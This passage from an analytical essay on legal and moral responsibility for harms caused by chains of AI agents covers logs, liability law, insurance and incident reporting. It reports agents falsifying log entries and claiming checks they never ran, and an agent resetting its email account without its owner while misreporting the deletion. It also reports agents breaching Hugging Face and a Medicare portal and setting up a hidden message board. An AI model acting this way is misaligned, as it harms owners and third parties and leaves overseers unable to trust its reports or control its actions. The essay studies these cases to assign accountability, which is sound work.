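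A false report can also cause the inaction under investigation. An agent that would have checked the backup may read that somebody already has, and so not check it. Srinivasan and colleagues guarded against this when they counted tests by giving an agent credit only if it had run the system on real data and seen the results, not if it had just read another agent's report. Owners could apply the same rule before they let an agent delete anything.

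The software around the agents should therefore write the log and store it where the agents can't edit it. Agents falsified entries in some of the July transcripts, and their incentive to do so may grow. Anderson warns that if developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a group's work, agents will have reason to claim credit falsely or hide what they did. Asking the agents afterwards is a poor substitute for a log. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about responsibility had little to do with how they had treated their partners.

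If the record is good, an investigator can also test the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues have one agent find the point of failure, a second repair it and a third review the repair, and then they run the workflow again. If the failure disappears, the repair works, but the diagnosis may still be wrong, because a repair can prevent a harm without fixing its cause. For example, a program that rejects any payment above the cap would stop the overspending no matter which agent caused it.

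## Who answers for harm done through a chain of agents

Nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI agent, so a person or company has to answer for any harm it does. Even a complete record of what each agent did doesn't settle who that is. The first case in *Agents of Chaos* involved only one agent, but several parties could still be held responsible.

### The secret that cost Ash its email

Shapira and colleagues tested how Ash would handle a secret. Natalie Shapira, who had no authority over Ash, got it to agree to keep a fictional password secret. Ash then revealed that the secret existed, but not the password, and she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under further pressure, it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reset the account without consulting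 Chris, Ash's owner.

The paper describes the damage inconsistently. According to the case summary, Ash disabled its local email client, but according to the discussion, it "deleted the owner's entire mail server". The details support the milder version. Ash wiped the email software on its own machine and lost access to its mailbox, but the messages were on the servers of its email provider, ProtonMail. Chris found the secret email still in the mailbox on ProtonMail's website, although Ash had reported it as deleted. The "mail server" was probably a local program that connected Ash to ProtonMail. Chris had to reinstall it by hand, which was annoying because the first installation had taken a long time.

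Another agent soon wrongly blamed Ash, putting it on an "arrests" list for accessing and deleting Shapira's password without authorisation. Shapira had supplied the password herself and asked Ash to delete it, and the email still existed.

Shapira and colleagues name four people or companies that could be blamed, including the requester, the owner and the model provider. The requester approved the reset twice after a clear warning, which would make an ordinary stranger the obvious choice, but the laboratory had invited her to try to break the agents. The owner could have restricted what Ash did for strangers. The model provider, Moonshot AI, had trained a model that gave in to repeated requests.

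The case against the framework's developers is weaker than the paper suggests. Shapira and colleagues blame the developers for giving Ash unrestricted use of the command line, but when describing the set-up, they list this as one of their own choices for the project.

### A second agent with another owner

Suppose Ash had asked Jarvis for help. Jarvis's owner in the study, Danny, is fictional, but imagine that he is real and that the two agents share a mail server, which only Jarvis can reset. Ash writes, "The user has approved a reset." Jarvis resets the server, and Chris and Danny both lose their stored email.

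With two owners now involved, and possibly two frameworks and two model providers, the number of candidates who could be held responsible grows from four to as many as seven. Each also has a better excuse. Shapira approved a reset of Ash's account and had never heard of Danny. Chris can say that Ash only sent a message. Danny can say that the message misled Jarvis, because "the user" sounds like someone with authority.

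Nobody has authority over both Ash and Jarvis. Chris can change Ash's permissions and read its logs, and Danny can do the same for Jarvis, but neither can inspect the other's agent. If both agents had belonged to Chris, he could have noticed that one took requests from strangers and could pass them to the other, which could wipe a server.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for certain harms done by machines. Applied to Ash and Jarvis, their argument has three steps:

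1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew that it was likely and could control whether it happened.
2. No human had both this knowledge and this control over the loss of Danny's email.
3. Therefore no human is responsible for it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that a manufacturer can't foresee what such a machine will do, so society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for its actions.

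The first step is too strict. A driver who never has the brakes checked doesn't know they will fail and can't stop the car when they do, but is still responsible for the crash. It is enough that the driver should have known of the risk and could have dealt with it earlier. By this standard, everyone in the example had some relevant knowledge and some control.

| | Knew or should have known | Could control |
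|---|---|---|
| **Shapira** | That Ash would reset an email account | Whether to approve the reset |
| **Chris** | That strangers could send Ash requests | Ash's permissions |
| **Danny** | That other agents could send Jarvis requests | Jarvis's permissions |
| **Developers and providers** | That agents sometimes obey the wrong person | Default settings and training |

Matthias's argument still has force when nobody could have anticipated even the general kind of harm. But fewer harms by agents now meet that condition, because so many incidents have been published. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that agents often act too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail. His testimony supports the claim that humans lack control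 over particular actions, but it also means that a company running such agents knows it isn't watching them closely.

The second step is more plausible, because one person may have the knowledge and another the control. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed. Perhaps no individual there had both the knowledge and the control, but OpenAI as a company did, and people can hold a company responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that some authors use "responsibility gap" for this situation, in which a group is responsible but no single member is.

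Chris and Danny do not belong to a common organisation that could take the blame for both, which makes theirs the best case for a real gap in responsibility. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more broadly that groups of agents lack the chain of command that settles ultimate responsibility in human organisations. But if one company runs all the agents, the chain of command continues above the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator can't see much of its subagents' reasoning and the subagents lack the wider context. The chain breaks only where the agents have different owners.

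Even there, the conclusion doesn't follow. In a 1980 paper about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He held that officials can still be personally responsible for what they contributed, and rejected the habits of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Likewise, Chris may be responsible for letting strangers direct Ash, and Danny for letting Jarvis wipe a server on another agent's word, although neither is responsible for the whole chain.

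In practice, the risk is often that people blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish wrote in 2019 about "moral crumple zones". The human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. If Danny had clicked "approve" on a vague request from Jarvis, he would probably have been blamed, however little he could have learned from it.

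### Critics of the gap

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover the cases it raises. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be a problem.

The answer to the second challenge depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. Danny can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame, but neither he nor anyone else will learn from it what went wrong. *AUDITA* (2026) therefore proposes certified records of agents' conduct, meant to address the gaps in culpability and public accountability.

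*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a responsibility gap, offering a proof within a formal model that accountability must fail once agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold. The proof assumes that every framework "from Roman tort law to the EU AI Act" needs at least one party with enough causal involvement and enough knowledge. Roman law is a counterexample, because the owner of an animal that did damage had to pay for it or hand the animal over, whether or not the owner could have known what the animal would do. The theorem may be sound for responsibility that requires knowledge, but much accident law does not require it.

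### Whether such chains have a precedent

Shapira and colleagues write that chains of agents diffuse accountability in ways that have "no clear precedent in single-agent or traditional software systems". This would be too strong as a claim about the law.

Courts have long dealt with harms that nobody can trace to one person. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a shot hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't prove whose shot it was. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could show that his shot had not caused the injury. Supply chains are another precedent. When a part from one company fails in another company's car, the injured driver can usually claim from the carmaker, and the two companies then argue about who ultimately pays.

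Automated trading is the closest parallel. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. US market regulators reported that a large automated sale had set off a sharp fall, during which high-speed trading programs kept reselling futures contracts to one another. In one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The programs belonged to different firms, and each was responding to the others' output.

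Regulators could reconstruct these events because exchanges know their members and record every order. Trading programs also communicate only through orders in a fixed format. They can't persuade one another to take on a new task or set up an unofficial channel inside a package manager, as the agents at OpenAI did with their message board. Responsibility has long had to be divided among several parties, so the main new element is the way requests travel between agents.

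### How the law assigns fault without one culprit

Under agency law, an employer usually answers for what an employee does in the course of the job, but not for what the employee does on a "frolic" of their own. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it rather than as an employee, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). On this view, Danny could not defend himself by claiming that Jarvis had gone on a frolic.

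Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that no single rule suits every case. If a person uses an agent as a plain tool, the ordinary law on defective products applies. If the person and the agent plan the work together, the closest parallels are the rules on independent contractors and professional malpractice. If the agent drifts away from its task, courts can borrow from the law on frolics and from strict product liability. Yao would have courts use the log to find where the agent departed from what it was authorised to do. With Ash and Jarvis, that would require both owners' logs.

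Few courts have tested either view. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects US courts to follow *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. The tribunal's decisions don't bind US courts, and the case involved a single chatbot on the airline's own website.

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Experts quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* point out that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as incidents become more common. Several people can be negligent at once, so Danny could sue both Chris and Shapira. They could reply that his own carelessness with Jarvis contributed to the harm.

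Suppose Danny loses $10,000 and a court finds Shapira 50% at fault, Chris 30% and Danny himself 20%. Danny is then entitled to $8,000. If Shapira has no money, joint and several liability lets Danny collect the full $8,000 from Chris, who then has to try to recover $5,000 from her. Under several liability, Chris pays only his own $3,000 and Danny bears the rest. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses and several liability to other losses, such as distress. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect in full from any defendant who can pay, but it can make a minor contributor pay for nearly everything.

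Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the damage the defect causes, however careful it was. US courts are only beginning to apply this rule to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to go ahead. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the court focused on alleged design defects, such as the lack of an age check. The court did not decide whether the product was defective.

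None of these rules fits well with hacking laws that require intent. If an agent breaks into a computer and no human meant it to, treating the agent as an instrument makes the break-in its user's act, but the user still lacks the required intent.

### The European rules of December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it covers software and AI systems however companies supply them, including as cloud services. The claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a link between the two, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence and may presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

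Some of the rules seem well suited to chains of agents. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a court judging whether a product is defective has to consider the product's ability to keep learning and the risks of connecting it to other products. A company could not easily excuse its agent by saying it picked up a bad practice from another agent, because that is a foreseeable effect of connecting them. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* says the aim is to ensure that a consumer can always identify at least one party to pursue.

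A second agent may count as part of the first product. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* reports that, under the German draft law, a component can be a service that is integrated into a product or connected with it. A subagent that a company builds into its assistant could meet this definition, but an unrelated agent that the assistant meets in a chat room probably couldn't.

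The Directive would help Danny little, however. It covers destroyed data only if the victim did not use it for professional purposes. In the study's invented biography, Danny is a freelance graphic designer, so he could claim for family letters but not for his clients' files. Companies can't claim at all, which would exclude Hugging Face. The Directive also makes manufacturers and sellers liable, so Chris would not be liable merely for configuring Ash badly. It excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable.

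By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its national law implementing the directive, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on fault-based claims, would have been more relevant to careless owners, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Each country's own law therefore governs such claims, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

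### California's rule and the Hugging Face lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Under Assembly Bill 316, Chris could not defend himself by saying that Ash had acted on its own. He could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that his conduct did not cause it, or that Danny and Shapira were also at fault. In a long chain, each defendant is likely to argue that the others were also at fault.

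On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused others to do so, in breach of California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites section 1714.46 to block the defence that the agents did it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

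The section removes a defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. LASST can argue that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges poor supervision. It is uncertain whether that amounts to knowledge.

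The court may never decide who is responsible for the harm, because Hugging Face is not a party to the suit and LASST bases its own right to sue on the staff and money it used to respond to the incident. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other companies' systems and change how OpenAI develops AI.

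The Senate hearing at which Painter testified concerned the same attack, in which about 700 agents took part. OpenAI developed the agents, ran them and set their tasks, so there was no second owner to share the blame. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore not show how to divide responsibility between the owners of Ash and Jarvis.

US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to relax the requirement of intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. An operator and a developer could therefore both be liable for the same attack.

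Contracts may shift the cost in the other direction. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or the customer ultimately pays, but it does not bind an outsider like Danny, who never agreed to it.

### A named owner for every agent

Shapira and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shavit and colleagues, who recommend agent identifiers that lead back to a human. A stricter version would require every agent to have a named owner who must pay for the harm it does, so that victims would at least know whom to sue. Some countries similarly make a car's owner liable for accidents.

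The main objection is that the named owner takes the blame for actions they had little control over, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Chris did not train the model and couldn't have predicted that it would give up its own email to keep a stranger's secret. A business could also register its agents to a subsidiary with no assets.

The objection is weaker if the rule separates payment from blame. The owner pays the victim first and can then recover money from a developer or another owner who was more at fault. The owner also decides whether to run the agent and with what permissions. An owner may still be unable to pay, and listing their name in a register does not solve that problem.

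### Duties on whoever connects agents

*Operational Agency* (2026) considers agents that absorb a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform such as Moltbook. It may be impossible to trace the harm to any one owner's choices, but the platform's operator chose to let agents interact without restrictions. The paper argues that courts should judge this choice by the same duty of care as a developer's decision to leave out a content filter.

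One objection to this is that the operator of a channel neither writes the messages nor sees what the agents do afterwards. Strict duties might also lead operators to close channels like the one where Doug taught Mira to download papers. Some channels also have no willing operator, such as the message board, which nobody at OpenAI set up.

A duty of reasonable care does not require an operator to prevent all harm. An operator can identify senders, keep records and cut off traffic that is growing out of control. Similarly, since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers that give customers access to an exchange to maintain risk controls, even though the customers decide what to trade. If agents improvise a channel, the duty could fall on whoever runs the system hosting it once they know about the channel. OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' board weeks before the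 attack.

### Compulsory insurance

If the law required owners to insure their agents, Danny would get his money even if Chris and Shapira had none. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more for an agent that can wipe a server on request.

But insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 owners of AI agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the agents run on one base model and a flaw in it triggers every claim at once, the average is the same, but about once in a hundred years the insurer owes $1 billion. The insurer also has little past data for estimating the 1%. Moody's describes insurers as used to technologies that spread slowly while information about their safety accumulates.

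Insurers can limit how many agents on one base model they cover, which would also encourage owners to use different models. Owners could share the risk of very large losses, as US nuclear operators already do. Each operator has to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Someone would still have to estimate how likely many agents are to fail together, and a low estimate would make dangerous agents too cheap to run.

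### Incident reporting

Australia's government plans to make AI companies report incidents in which their models act out of control. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

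A government review recommended mandatory reporting, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all its recommendations in November, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The official announcement set no deadlines or penalties.

Companies must find incidents before they can report them, and searching is expensive. OpenAI told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that it had delayed reporting because it wanted to understand the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

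A duty to report gives companies a reason to watch their agents as they work, which is more useful than searching old records. OpenAI says that after it began monitoring its tests in real time, it told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it is better to report early with partial information. OpenAI and the inquiry both support compulsory reporting, which suggests there will be more disagreement over the details than over whether to require it.

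The Medicare breach involved a single agent, and one company had all the records. In the example chain, Chris's log would contain only a message to Jarvis, and Danny's only a request and a reset, so both owners might fail to recognise an incident worth reporting. The authority receiving the reports would need to be able to match them. The Australian announcement also did not define when a model is out of control. A narrow definition could exclude the example, because Ash and Jarvis would each have done what somebody asked.
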